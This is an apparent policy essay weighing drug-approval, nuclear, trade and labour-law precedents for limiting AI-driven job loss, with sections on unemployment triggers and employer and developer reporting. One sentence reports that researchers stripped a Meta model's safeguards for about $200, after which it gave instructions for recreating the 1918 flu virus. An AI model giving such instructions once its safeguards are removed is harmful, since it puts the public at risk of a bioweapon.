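The 1962 law removed many ineffective drugs from sale. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products it had approved under the old rules and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

The law also seems to have reduced the number of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number by more than half, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. His critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and had also happened in other countries.

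The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to weigh delay against safety. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who studied how far American approvals lagged behind British ones, estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. But its manufacturer had already withdrawn the tablets from general use in Britain in 1975, because they damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Wardell chose a bad example, but he was right that delay did harm, because other drugs of the same type turned out to save many lives.

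The best evidence on the speed of drug review comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years of life lost to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and companies later withdrew was 56,000. So an agency with enough staff can reduce delay without giving up the tests. These estimates don't show whether the tests are too strict or too lenient overall, because the law sped up reviews without changing how much proof reviewers required.

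### Why a drug trial for AI jobs wouldn't work

Drug approval is a popular model for regulating AI. In October 2026, Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reported that an AI pioneer wanted governments to treat AI like "medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy". Dodwell (2026), in *AI’s looming impact on jobs warrants some brakes on development*, applies the drug comparison to employment, arguing that drugs can't be sold without thorough testing, so AI, whose effects are just as uncertain, should face rules that countries agree on.

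Requiring proof of efficacy would work against protecting jobs, because the better a model did a claims handler's work, the more easily it would pass. Unreliable models would fail, but they displace the fewest people because employers don't trust them.

Requiring proof of safety is more promising, but "safe" would need a new meaning. The patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, so the FDA can compare them in the same people. When an insurer replaces claims handlers with AI, the insurer benefits and the handlers lose their jobs. A regulator could add up the gains and losses across everyone, but then AI might well pass. Dodwell himself cites a World Economic Forum forecast that changes in the labour market will create 170 million jobs by 2030 and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. If the regulator instead refused any model that put people out of work,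 it would block nearly every useful business tool.

The FDA has never used either rule to protect workers. In 1977 it approved cimetidine, a stomach ulcer pill that left far fewer patients needing surgery, and nobody suggested keeping it off the market to protect surgeons' incomes.

Measuring the effect on jobs would be difficult too. A regulator could let some firms use a new model and make others wait, as in a drug trial. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied something similar at a company that gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 customer service workers in stages, and found that it raised their productivity by about 15%. But such a study can't measure what happens to employment elsewhere. A company using the AI might win customers from a rival, whose staff would then lose their jobs while counting as untreated.

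A trial could reduce this problem by comparing whole regions. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues did this in France with a programme that helped unemployed graduates find work. They varied the share of jobseekers who got help across 235 areas and found that some of the programme's gains came from making it harder for other jobseekers to find work. A government could allow a model to be used for, say, payroll work in some regions first. But an employer in Ohio could send its payroll to a firm in Texas that was allowed to use the model, so the trial would work best for jobs that have to be done locally. It would also take a year or more, by which time developers would have replaced the model several times.

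### The legal case for regulating AI itself

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) make the fullest legal argument for controlling AI as a technology, including during research and development, instead of only regulating particular uses. They count unemployment and inequality among AI's harms. They say their argument isn't Luddite, because they also expect AI to bring enormous benefits.

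Arbel and colleagues give several reasons why AI is different from earlier technologies. Models acquire abilities that their makers didn't plan, and nobody fully understands how they work. They are easy to copy and increasingly act on their own. If a regulator waits for a harmful use to appear, the model may already be in wide use. Arbel and colleagues recommend precaution because nobody can be sure how large the benefits or the dangers will be.

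This is a good argument about biological weapons but a weaker one about job loss. An unexpected ability to help build a weapon could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody used it, but an unexpected ability to do payroll displaces nobody until employers reorganise around it. That takes months or years, so regulators can see the harm growing and respond. Their point about copying also weakens their argument here. They describe researchers who spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million, after which it gave instructions for recreating the 1918 flu virus. If those safeguards can be removed so cheaply, a built-in refusal to do accounts wouldn't last long in any model that people can download.

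Their argument has some force because AI can affect many industries at once, whereas regulators usually deal with a technology one industry at a time. A general-purpose model could displace accountants, translators and call-centre workers in the same year. An insurance regulator would see only the job losses among claims handlers, and might reasonably conclude that they could find work elsewhere. An agency with data from every large developer is needed to look at all the occupations together, but it doesn't need the power to veto new models.

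### Which tools carry over?

The nuclear industry does have a rule for harm that comes from a plant working properly. Every reactor produces radioactive waste, however safely it runs. Congress let reactors keep running and, under a 1982 law, charged nuclear companies a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold. In return, the government promised to dispose of the waste. A fee on AI use that funded help for displaced workers would follow the same principle.

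But the government collected tens of billions of dollars under that programme and never opened a permanent waste site. In 2014 it stopped charging the fee after companies took it to court. Much of the waste is still at the power plants. An AI fee could fail in the same way if Congress collected the money without setting up payments to workers at the same time.

Nuclear insurance might be a better model for people who doubt that mass displacement will happen. Each reactor must have $500 million of private insurance. Reactor owners contribute more only if an accident costs more than that, when they must pay up to about $166 million per reactor, for a pool of roughly $16 billion. Congress could similarly make AI companies liable for payments due only if unemployment rose very high. Someone who thought premise 1 was false would expect the companies to owe nothing.

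The pool would have to be much larger, though. Wage supplements on the scale of Beraja and Zorzi's estimate would cost $160 billion for 8 million workers, ten times the nuclear pool. AI companies whose products had replaced that many people might well be able to pay, but a developer that was losing money despite its sales might not. It is also harder to tell whether AI caused a rise in unemployment than to recognise a nuclear accident, so the law would need a clear rule for when companies must pay.

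| Tool | Comes from | Use against job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capital rules and plans for orderly failure | Banks | None for workers; useful if developers go bankrupt |
| Stress tests | Banks | Good for lenders and benefit funds, poor for individual models |
| A licence before building or release | Nuclear power, drugs | Slows everything, including uses that help workers |
| State control of materials and secrets | Nuclear power | Very poor once anyone can download a capable model |
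| Fees for the side effects of normal operation | Nuclear power | Good, if the money reaches displaced workers |
| Shared liability that falls due after a disaster | Nuclear power | Promising, but needs a clear rule for when to pay |
| Approval for particular uses | Drugs | Possible where the law already controls who may do the work |
| Monitoring after release | Drugs | Good, because displacement appears only as employers use a model |

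Approval for particular uses only partly controls how a product is used, even for drugs. The FDA approves a medicine for certain conditions, but doctors can legally prescribe it for others and often do. Employers would have even more freedom with a general-purpose model. An employer could buy a model approved only for assisting accountants and then have it do the accounts itself. A rule about use is easier to enforce when it applies to a licensed professional or institution, as with Illinois's law on mental health treatment.

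Monitoring is the easiest tool to defend. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and went on sale in the United States in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after further research confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks, and David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that it had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. The trials before approval had been too small and too short to settle whether the drug raised that risk. If several years of trials can fail to reveal a heart attack risk, no test before release will predict what a new model will do to employment across a whole economy. Developers' records of how customers use their models, matched with payroll data, would give regulators a much better chance of noticing job losses while they were still limited to a few occupations.

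## What happened when governments slowed machines or imports to protect jobs?

Job protection has worked best where employers paid workers to accept a change, and worst where governments tried to block it. Governments and unions took these measures to limit job loss, unlike the rules for banks, reactors and drugs, so the results bear directly on premise 5, that controls would work at an acceptable cost.

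### The West Coast docks, 1960

In the 1950s, union rules made loading a ship on the American West Coast slow and expensive. Eight men usually worked in each hold, even when four could do the job. Dockworkers sometimes had to unpack and repack goods that arrived on pallets. According to Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, the union saw that trucks and railways were taking its cargo. In 1957 it informally decided to let employers pay to end the rules.

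The Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents the employers, reached a deal with the union in October 1960. PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. In return, they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. Most of the money went on early retirement and similar benefits. The rest backed a guarantee of minimum weekly pay, only for men who were already fully registered, if machines or new methods cut their hours, but not if trade slumped.

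The guarantee never paid out because average hours stayed above the guaranteed 35 a week. In 1966, the 8,726 men still working shared a surplus of $13 million. Keesling cites an estimate that employers gained a net $120 million, about four times the size of the fund.

Growing trade made this much easier. According to Keesling's figures, dockworkers' total hours rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966, even though they moved more cargo per hour. The large drop in hours came later, as shipping containers spread. By 1977 the ports handled nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960 with 12.0 million hours of work. Labour cost per hour had risen from $4.13 to $15.53, an increase of more than 80% after inflation, yet the labour cost of moving a ton had fallen by a third, even without adjusting for inflation.

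The 1966 contract dropped the pay guarantee and offered older men $13,000 to retire, reducing the sum for each month they stayed on. In 1971, disputes over containers, wages and a new guarantee led to a 134-day strike. The union won guaranteed pay for 36 hours a week.

Registered dockworkers did well overall. People who would have become dockworkers if the work hadn't halved lost out, and nobody compensated them. Young people who can't get a first job in programming or customer service are in a similar position today, and a deal between employers and existing staff would probably leave them out too.

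### The East Coast docks, 2025

East Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. In a statement on the talks, the ILA said it accepted new technology "only when a human being remains at the helm". The contract that followed covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports and runs until 30 September 2030, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

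The longshore contract raises pay by 62% over six years and keeps an existing ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction", according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Employers need the union's agreement to introduce any new technology, or an arbitrator's decision if they can't get it. They must also add one job for every semi-automated crane, existing or new. The Port of Virginia has 116 such cranes and plans 36 more, which would mean 152 added jobs. That is still less work than ordinary cranes provide, because each of those needs at least one operator.

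The 1960 deal protected particular people until they retired, while the 2025 contract protects positions, which new recruits can fill. That is better for young people who want to work on the docks. But the cost to shipping companies and their customers won't fall as today's workers retire, and the union can ask for the same ban again in 2030. Employers complain that American ports are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025).

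It is too early to measure the contract's effect on jobs or trade. The West Coast union accepted automated terminals in 2008 in return for better benefits. PMA (2025) reports that paid hours at those terminals grew more than twice as fast between 2015 and 2021 as at other terminals. The PMA has an obvious interest in a comparison that favors automation. The automated terminals may also have taken cargo from the others, in which case the figures don't show that automation created work overall.

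Both deals were private contracts, although politicians got involved. President Nixon obtained a court order that suspended the 1971 strike, and Trump publicly backed the ILA against automation before he took office in 2025. Dockworkers can win such terms because a strike closes the ports. Claims handlers have no comparable power, especially if their employer already has software that can do their work. They would probably need a law to get similar protection.

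### Imports from China

The United States did much less to slow the rise of Chinese imports after 1999. *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag* (2014), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes how Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated the resulting job losses. They found that direct competition from China explained only about 10% of the 5.8 million American manufacturing jobs lost between 1999 and 2011. Including the factories' suppliers doubled the estimate, and a similar number of jobs disappeared outside manufacturing. With the effects on local spending, the total came to between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs.

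That is at most 200,000 jobs a year, in a country with over 130 million jobs. National unemployment was below 5% in 2006 and 2007, while some factory towns were in serious trouble.

The national total is disputed. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a critique (AEI) arguing that the best-known studies mainly compare regions with one another. If employment grows by 1% in a factory town and 3% elsewhere, the comparison shows that the town did worse, but it doesn't show that the country lost jobs. The evidence that particular places and workers suffered is much stronger.

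The regions most exposed to Chinese imports eventually recovered, but most of the workers didn't. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that these regions had gained more jobs than they had lost by the end. The new jobs mostly went to young adults and immigrants, and many were in low-paid services such as shops and restaurants. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025) reports that former factory workers who moved to other sectors accounted for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing employment. Workers in the exposed regions also became less likely to move away.

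This strongly supports part of premise 3. The number of jobs in these regions recovered, but a man who lost a factory job at 45 might never have worked again. Economists had wrongly expected people to move to other towns and industries.

Federal help was too small to change this. The main programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that disability payments rose more than 30 times as much as payments from the programme in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports. Many people who might have retrained evidently left the workforce instead.

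Studies of the people the programme did reach have produced conflicting results. The research firm Mathematica found in 2012 that, four years later, participants still earned less than similar workers who had lost their jobs but not taken part. Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases went to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones, and found that the programme raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Hyman's method is more convincing, because chance largely decided which official an applicant got. The programme's main fault may therefore have been that it helped so few people.

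### Tariffs on washing machines and steel

In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on imported washing machines from almost everywhere. Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot estimated that this created about 1,800 American jobs, mostly because foreign companies opened factories in the United States. According to the American Economic Association's summary *The spillover effects of trade wars* (2020), the price of a washing machine rose by about $86. The price of a dryer rose by $92, even though the tariffs didn't cover dryers, because shops like to sell the two as a pair at the same price.

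The tariffs cost consumers an extra $1.5 billion a year, or about $815,000 for each job, enough to pay someone $60,000 a year for more than 13 years. Much of that money went to manufacturers and shops as higher revenue, so economists wouldn't count most of it as waste. But very little reached the workers the tariffs were supposed to help, and the government collected only $82 million.

Earlier tariffs on washing machines from particular countries barely raised prices and protected few American jobs, because manufacturers moved production to countries the tariffs didn't cover.

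Steel tariffs have a worse record because so many other companies use steel. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of 8 to 30% in March 2002 and removed them after 18 months. James Lake and Ding Liu found no significant gain in steel jobs, according to AEA's *Tariffs and local labor markets* (2025). Factories that used a lot of steel lost jobs, and those losses lasted for years after the tariffs ended.

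Trump's 25% steel tariff of 2018, imposed under the national-security provision Section 232, followed much the same pattern. By November 2019 there were about 1,000 more steel jobs, according to EconoFact's *Steel Tariffs and U.S. Jobs Revisited* (2020). But higher steel and aluminium prices meant about 75,000 fewer jobs in the rest of manufacturing. This comparison leaves out any steel jobs that the tariff may have saved. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute put the number of new steel jobs as high as 8,700, but still estimated that each one cost consumers about $900,000, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump's steel tariffs cost US consumers close to $900,000 per job*.

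The newer steel tariffs have raised American output, but in June 2026 S&P Global quoted an analyst who saw no increase in manufacturing jobs that he could tie to the tariffs.

Tariffs also can't stop job losses that come from technology, because a steel mill protected from imports can still make the same steel with fewer people. The Cato Institute, which favours free trade, says better technology was the main reason the American steel industry lost 75% of its jobs between 1962 and 2005.

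AI is more like steel than like washing machines, because businesses in every industry use it to make other things. If restrictions on developers made AI more expensive, an insurer might keep some claims handlers, while companies that use AI to expand might hire fewer people. The steel tariffs suggest that the loss in hiring can be much larger than the number of jobs saved, and harder for the public to see.

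### India's list of reserved products

In 1967 the Indian government reserved 47 products for small manufacturers, hoping that small workshops would employ more people than big factories. By 1996 the list had grown to more than 1,000 products, including nuts and bolts, floor tiles and shopping bags. The only official criterion was whether small companies could make the product.

By 1999, a company counted as "small" if it had no more than 10 million rupees of machinery, then about $230,000. Larger companies that already made a reserved product could keep making it, but the government capped their output. Other companies above the limit had to export most of what they made. These rules gave a successful maker of nuts and bolts good reason not to buy another machine.

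The government began removing products from the list in 1997 and removed the last ones in 2015. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) uses the differences in timing between products to study the effects from 2000 to 2007. Factories below the limit cut employment by about 4% when the policy ended, so its supporters were right that small factories needed protection. But factories above the limit increased employment by about 5%, and companies that started making the products grew even faster.

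Employment rose by about 6% in a district with an average share of jobs in the affected industries. Some of those jobs may have come from other districts, so the national gain could be smaller. Martin and colleagues found no sign that the reform had simply pushed people into unregistered workshops. Factories just below the old limit expanded the most, which suggests the rule had been limiting their growth.

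A policy meant to create jobs had therefore probably reduced them for decades. The people who would have worked in larger factories never knew they had missed out on those jobs, so they had no reason to campaign for change, while owners of small factories wanted to keep the list. Size limits in AI laws could also discourage growth. Under Sanders's share transfer, for example, a company approaching $200 million in AI sales would have a strong incentive to stop growing or split up.

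### China's courts and AI layoffs

China has begun to limit AI layoffs through ordinary employment law. On 28 April 2026, a court in Hangzhou published the case of Zhou, a worker who checked sentences written by AI. Caixin Global (2026) reports that his employer decided AI had reduced the need for his job, offered him another at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused.

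Chinese law lets a company end a contract after a "major change in objective circumstances", such as having to close part of the business. The court decided that adopting AI didn't count. According to the Vietnamese site index.vn, the court reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to become more competitive, and that such a large pay cut would shift the risk of that choice onto the worker. Officials in Beijing had publicised a similar case in late 2025.

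Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000), according to *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026). The company had already offered him 311,695 yuan in severance, according to Daily FT's *Chinese Court rules firms can’t lay off workers because of AI*. The award was probably in addition to the severance, because Chinese law doubles severance for an unlawful dismissal. If so, replacing Zhou cost the company about 23 months of his old salary.

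In practice the ruling works more like a tax on dismissals than a ban. A company that expects AI to do a job for ten years may still decide to pay. One that would save only a little, or isn't sure the AI will work, is more likely to keep its staff. Replacing workers in those cases does society the least good, so a charge is better targeted than a ban. But the ruling doesn't require companies to hire anyone, and it may discourage them from taking on permanent staff.

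China's leadership was urging industries to adopt AI widely when the court ruled, according to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), so the government is not trying to slow AI itself. *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) says officials are also trying to keep the labour market stable. Employers are therefore under pressure to use AI but can be held liable if they use it to replace workers they dismiss. The developer that supplied the AI owes those workers nothing and can keep improving its models.

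It is unclear how far this will go, because the Hangzhou case guides other courts but does not bind them. In November, 王 and 吴 were still proposing that the government reward companies that retrain displaced staff and move them into other jobs, penalise those that avoid their duties, and keep routes into work open for young people.

### Buying time or freezing an industry

| Case | Who got protection | How long | Who paid |
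|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Registered dockworkers | Five and a half years, then new contracts | Employers, who gained more than they paid |
| East Coast docks, 2025 | Holders of dock jobs, including new recruits | Until September 2030, unless renewed | Shipping companies and their customers |
| Steel tariffs, 2002 | Steelmakers | 18 months | Companies that used steel, and their workers |
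| Washing-machine tariffs, 2018 | Factories in the United States | Five years | People who bought washers and dryers |
| India's reserved products | Small manufacturers | Up to 48 years | Larger companies and the people they would have hired |
| Hangzhou ruling, 2026 | Existing employees | No end date | The employer |

An end date helps, but it isn't enough. The 2002 steel tariffs ended after 18 months, yet they did lasting damage and didn't save a significant number of steel jobs. A more important advantage of the 1960 deal was that the machines arrived immediately and the savings paid for the compensation. The deal also covered a fixed group of people, so its cost had to fall as they retired. India's list protected products, so retirements couldn't shrink it, and it grew to more than 20 times its original length.

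Governments couldn't easily copy the dockworkers' 1960 deal for AI. It involved one industry, one powerful union and a group of employers that could negotiate together, and cargo was growing fast enough to keep everyone busy for several years. If AI displaced people in many industries at once, there might be no growing industry to hire them. A law could still follow the same principle by letting companies automate and making them pay the people they displace. It would also have to cover young people looking for their first job, whom the 1960 deal left out.

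None of these measures restricted the inventors of a general technology. The dock agreements applied to ports, and the tariffs and the Indian list applied to particular products. They therefore offer no direct precedent for controlling AI developers to protect jobs. A supporter of such controls could fairly argue that there is no precedent because no earlier technology threatened so many occupations at once. But a rule can cover the whole economy without restricting developers. Chinese employment law, for example, already applies to employers in every industry, whichever company's AI they use.

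## Could regulators tell when to act?

Regulators would know within about a month that unemployment was rising, but they would struggle to tell whether AI was the cause. A rule that started controls at 10% unemployment would have triggered them three times since 1948, never because of AI. During a slow hiring freeze, it might not trigger them for years. Better rules are possible, but they need information that most American employers and developers don't yet have to supply.

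### Too early or too late

A government that restricts developers before unemployment rises has to rely on forecasts. The *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) from SCSP, a think tank on technology and national security, found "a great degree of directional uncertainty" about how AI is changing work. If experts can't agree on the direction of that change, they are unlikely to agree on how many jobs a restriction would save.

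Waiting also has a drawback, because late controls can only prevent further job losses. Once an insurer has closed its claims department and rebuilt its systems around AI, blocking next year's models won't bring the claims handlers back, since the insurer still has this year's model.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let *p* be the chance that AI really is causing mass displacement, *B* the net benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting makes sense when:

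*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

Suppose longer unemployment benefits would waste $5 billion in a false alarm and do $50 billion of good in a real one. The government should extend them if the probability that the alarm is real is above 9%. If a pause on new models would cost $200 billion in a false alarm and do $100 billion of good in a real one, that probability would have to be above 67%. These figures are invented, but they show why one trigger shouldn't start every policy. Evidence far too weak to justify a pause can still justify longer benefits or compulsory reporting.

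### Testing the 10% rule

Anthropic makes the unemployment rate the "primary trigger" for its tiers because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. Used alone, 10% would have been a poor guide:

| When unemployment was at least 10% | Peak | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 to June 1983 | 10.8% | High interest rates to bring down inflation |
| October 2009 | 10.0% | The financial crisis |
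| April to July 2020 | 14.8% | The pandemic |

The rule would also have been late. The 2007–09 recession ended in June 2009, four months before unemployment reached 10%. If a regulator had taken six months to set up controls after seeing the April 2020 figure, it would have finished in November, when the latest unemployment rate was 6.9%.

A real AI shock might not trigger the rule. In the earlier hiring-freeze example, unemployment rises towards 10% more and more slowly and is still only 9.7% after two years. People who give up looking for work would delay the trigger further. If 14 million Americans lost their jobs to AI and all kept looking, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 12%. If 5 million of them gave up, it would reach only 9.5%, too low to start the controls.

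New hiring can hide displacement too. If a million office workers lose their jobs while hospitals and builders hire a million people who were already unemployed, the unemployment rate doesn't change. That is reasonable for a trigger meant to detect danger to the whole economy, since total employment has held up, but a trigger meant to detect harm to the office workers would miss it.

Lowering the threshold would make the rule faster but less reliable, because unemployment has passed 7% in every decade since the 1950s. Regulators could also watch for a sudden rise in unemployment. The economist Claudia Sahm's rule signals a recession when the three-month average of unemployment is at least half a point above its low of the previous year. It signaled one in early 2008, when unemployment was about 5%, but also in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. The rule does not identify the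 cause of the rise in either case.

### A second condition

The most useful extra condition would compare workers whose jobs are exposed to AI with workers whose jobs aren't. In October 2009, unemployment was 15.5% among adults who hadn't finished high school and 4.7% among college graduates. In April 2020, the figures were 21.2% and 8.4%. College graduates' jobs are generally more exposed to AI, so a rule that required unemployment to rise more among exposed workers than among others probably wouldn't have been triggered either time.

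The result could depend on whether the rule measured rises in unemployment in percentage points or as ratios. From February to April 2020, unemployment rose by 6.5 percentage points among graduates and by 15.5 among people who hadn't finished high school, but only the graduate rate more than quadrupled. A rule that used ratios could have led regulators to attribute pandemic job losses to AI.

This condition could miss job losses that spread from exposed workers to everyone else. Legislators might prefer to check whether output is holding up while employment falls, as it should if machines are doing the work, but this test could mistake other job losses for ones caused by AI. American output was back to its level before the 2008 financial crisis by 2011, with unemployment still around 9%, and AI had nothing to do with it. The test could also block controls in the crisis their supporters fear,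 because output would fall if AI job losses caused a collapse in spending.

The exposure comparison, backed up by developers' records, is therefore the better choice. If unemployment rose most among accountants and the records showed companies handing whole accounting tasks to AI, that would be fairly strong evidence that AI caused the job losses. This conclusion could still be wrong if a recession had put accountants out of work for other reasons, but then two separate sources would have to be misleading in the same direction.

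### Other warning signs

Anthropic would also have governments watch wages, underemployment, participation in the labour force and labour's share of national income. Each possible trigger has a different weakness:

| Signal | When it becomes available | What could set it off wrongly | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | About three weeks after the survey week | Any recession | People who stop looking for work |
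| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Within weeks, if payroll firms share their data | Employers wanting fewer graduates for other reasons | Job losses among older workers |
| Labour's share of income | More than a month after each quarter, with later revisions | Ordinary swings in profits | The first few million job losses |
| AI use by occupation | Almost at once to developers | Use that helps staff instead of replacing them | Models that companies run on their own machines |
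| Tests of what models can do | Before release | Abilities that employers don't use | Displacement by older, cheaper models |

Among labour-market measures, hiring of young workers gives the earliest warning. A trigger set at a 10% shortfall in their employment in jobs exposed to AI would have gone off by July 2025, when national unemployment was a little over 4%. Researchers still disagree about whether AI caused that shortfall, so it would justify collecting more data but would be a poor reason to stop a product launch.

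Labour's share of output is a much slower indicator. In the earlier illustration, losing 8 million jobs shifted a little over 2% of output away from workers. The share has fallen by more than that since 2000, and economists still disagree about why.

Capability tests are the only signal that comes before any harm, but so far they have predicted unemployment poorly. A trigger based on whether models can do some software tasks that take a person a full working day would already have gone off, with unemployment at 4.0%.

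### How long the figures take

The monthly unemployment rate comes out quickly for an official statistic. It describes the week that includes the 12th of the month. Blake (2026) reports in *List of companies laying off employees in December* that the October 2026 rate, 4.1%, came out on 6 November. A careful rule would average three months to avoid reacting to random variation, which adds to the delay. In the hiring-freeze example, a trigger set at a three-month average of 7% would go off early in the seventh month.

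Job counts can also be badly wrong at first. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that its count for that March was 911,000 jobs too high. Figures can also be missing altogether. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the household survey that month. A law that tied controls to these figures would need a rule for missing months. Otherwise, a shutdown could accidentally delay the controls or prolong them.

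### Asking employers

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI when they file notice of large layoffs. Since March 2025, the form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick the box must name the technology, according to the National Law Review. By February 2026, the state had received more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers. No employer had blamed AI in those notices, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

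That is hard to believe. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers across the country blamed AI for 54,694 job cuts announced in the first eleven months of 2025, nearly 5% of the total. At that rate, AI would have accounted for about 1,300 of the New York workers. It seems more likely that employers avoided the box than that New York was unusual. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

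Employers have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and to keep quiet about it. Crediting AI can make layoffs look modern and planned when the real cause is weak sales or too much hiring, but telling a state agency that AI contributed brings only bad publicity. Fortune (2024) described an "AI two-step" in which companies show investors how much work AI can do but avoid linking it to job cuts. The chief executive of the delivery company UPS said that new technology, including AI, had helped make its largest layoffs possible, and a spokesperson later said that AI wasn't replacing workers.

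Companies would be more tempted to keep quiet if their answers had consequences. Under a levy of $20,000 for each job lost to AI, a company that ticked the box for 500 layoffs would owe $10 million. Regulators could make lying riskier by comparing a company's filings with what it tells investors, since American law already punishes misleading statements to shareholders.

California now requires much more detail. Under a law the governor signed on 30 September (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026), an employer planning a mass layoff substantially due to AI must list the jobs, the tasks AI will take over and the type of system. The notice must have the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. Employers must give notice 60 days ahead, so these notices are one of the few official sources that could show job losses before they happen. But the law covers only workplaces that have employed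 at least 75 people in the past year, and a layoff counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 50 people within 30 days.

An earlier version of SB 951 would also have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, or face a penalty of up to $500 a day. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026) and instead asked for a report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The final law therefore doesn't require employers to report when they stop hiring because of AI, which is the kind of displacement with the strongest evidence.

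In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Lawmakers were still pressing the governor to act on it in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Annual reports would help researchers, but they would arrive too slowly to trigger controls on AI companies.

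### The Hawley–Warner bill

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), proposed by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would make listed companies and federal agencies report every three months how many people they laid off because of AI, how many they hired because of it, how many posts they left unfilled because of it, and how many people they were retraining. The labour secretary would decide which private companies also had to report.

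Companies would have 30 days after each quarter to file, and the government would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end. A layoff on 2 January could therefore stay out of the published figures until the end of May.

Counting unfilled jobs is an improvement on layoff notices, but the bill counts a job only if somebody held it during the previous quarter. A growing company that used AI instead of creating 500 new junior jobs would report none of them. The bill applies only to effects "substantially due" to AI, a phrase it doesn't define. Its text sets no penalty for filing a false report or failing to file one.

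Hawley cites forecasts of 10 to 20% unemployment within five years in support of the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025). Someone who thinks those forecasts are absurd has just as good a reason to support the bill, because its figures could prove the forecasts wrong.

### Asking developers

Developers' records would help check employers' answers. Anthropic wants governments to collect data on how much and how intensively people use AI, and to set up a small unit that tracks AI in each sector of the economy. It compares this unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created after the Second World War. Anthropic already publishes some data about Claude, but accepts that one company's figures can't describe the whole economy.

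Developers could send each business customer's usage records to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in confidence. The bureau could match them with the wage records that employers file with their states every quarter. It could then see whether companies that automated heavily went on to shed accountants much faster than similar companies. Most states' wage records don't include occupations, though, so those states would have to start collecting them.

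Developers would have reasons to misreport how much work their models do. A company that feared restrictions could classify a task as "assistance" when the model did nearly all of it. Auditors would need to check a sample of the records while protecting customers' confidential information.

### One formula for the whole economy

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a single score for judging whether more automation is good for people:

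score = agency × wellbeing × economic stability

The score multiplies agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. Agency depends on employment, adequate wages and what happens to the time that automation frees. Wellbeing rises when people have more time for family and rest. Economic stability combines output, inequality and employment.

The trigger depends mostly on *r*, the share of freed working time that people get to spend on family and rest. Kandasamy calculates a minimum *r*, below which any automation does harm:

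minimum *r* = 1 − *g*(1 − *G*)/(*kd* + *g*(1 − *G*))

Here *g* is the productivity gain from full automation, *G* is income inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, *k* is how strongly inequality responds to automation, and *d* is the share of the gains that owners capture. Kandasamy sets *r* at 0.10 for the United States, below the minimum, and concludes that pausing further automation or reviewing it more closely may be warranted.

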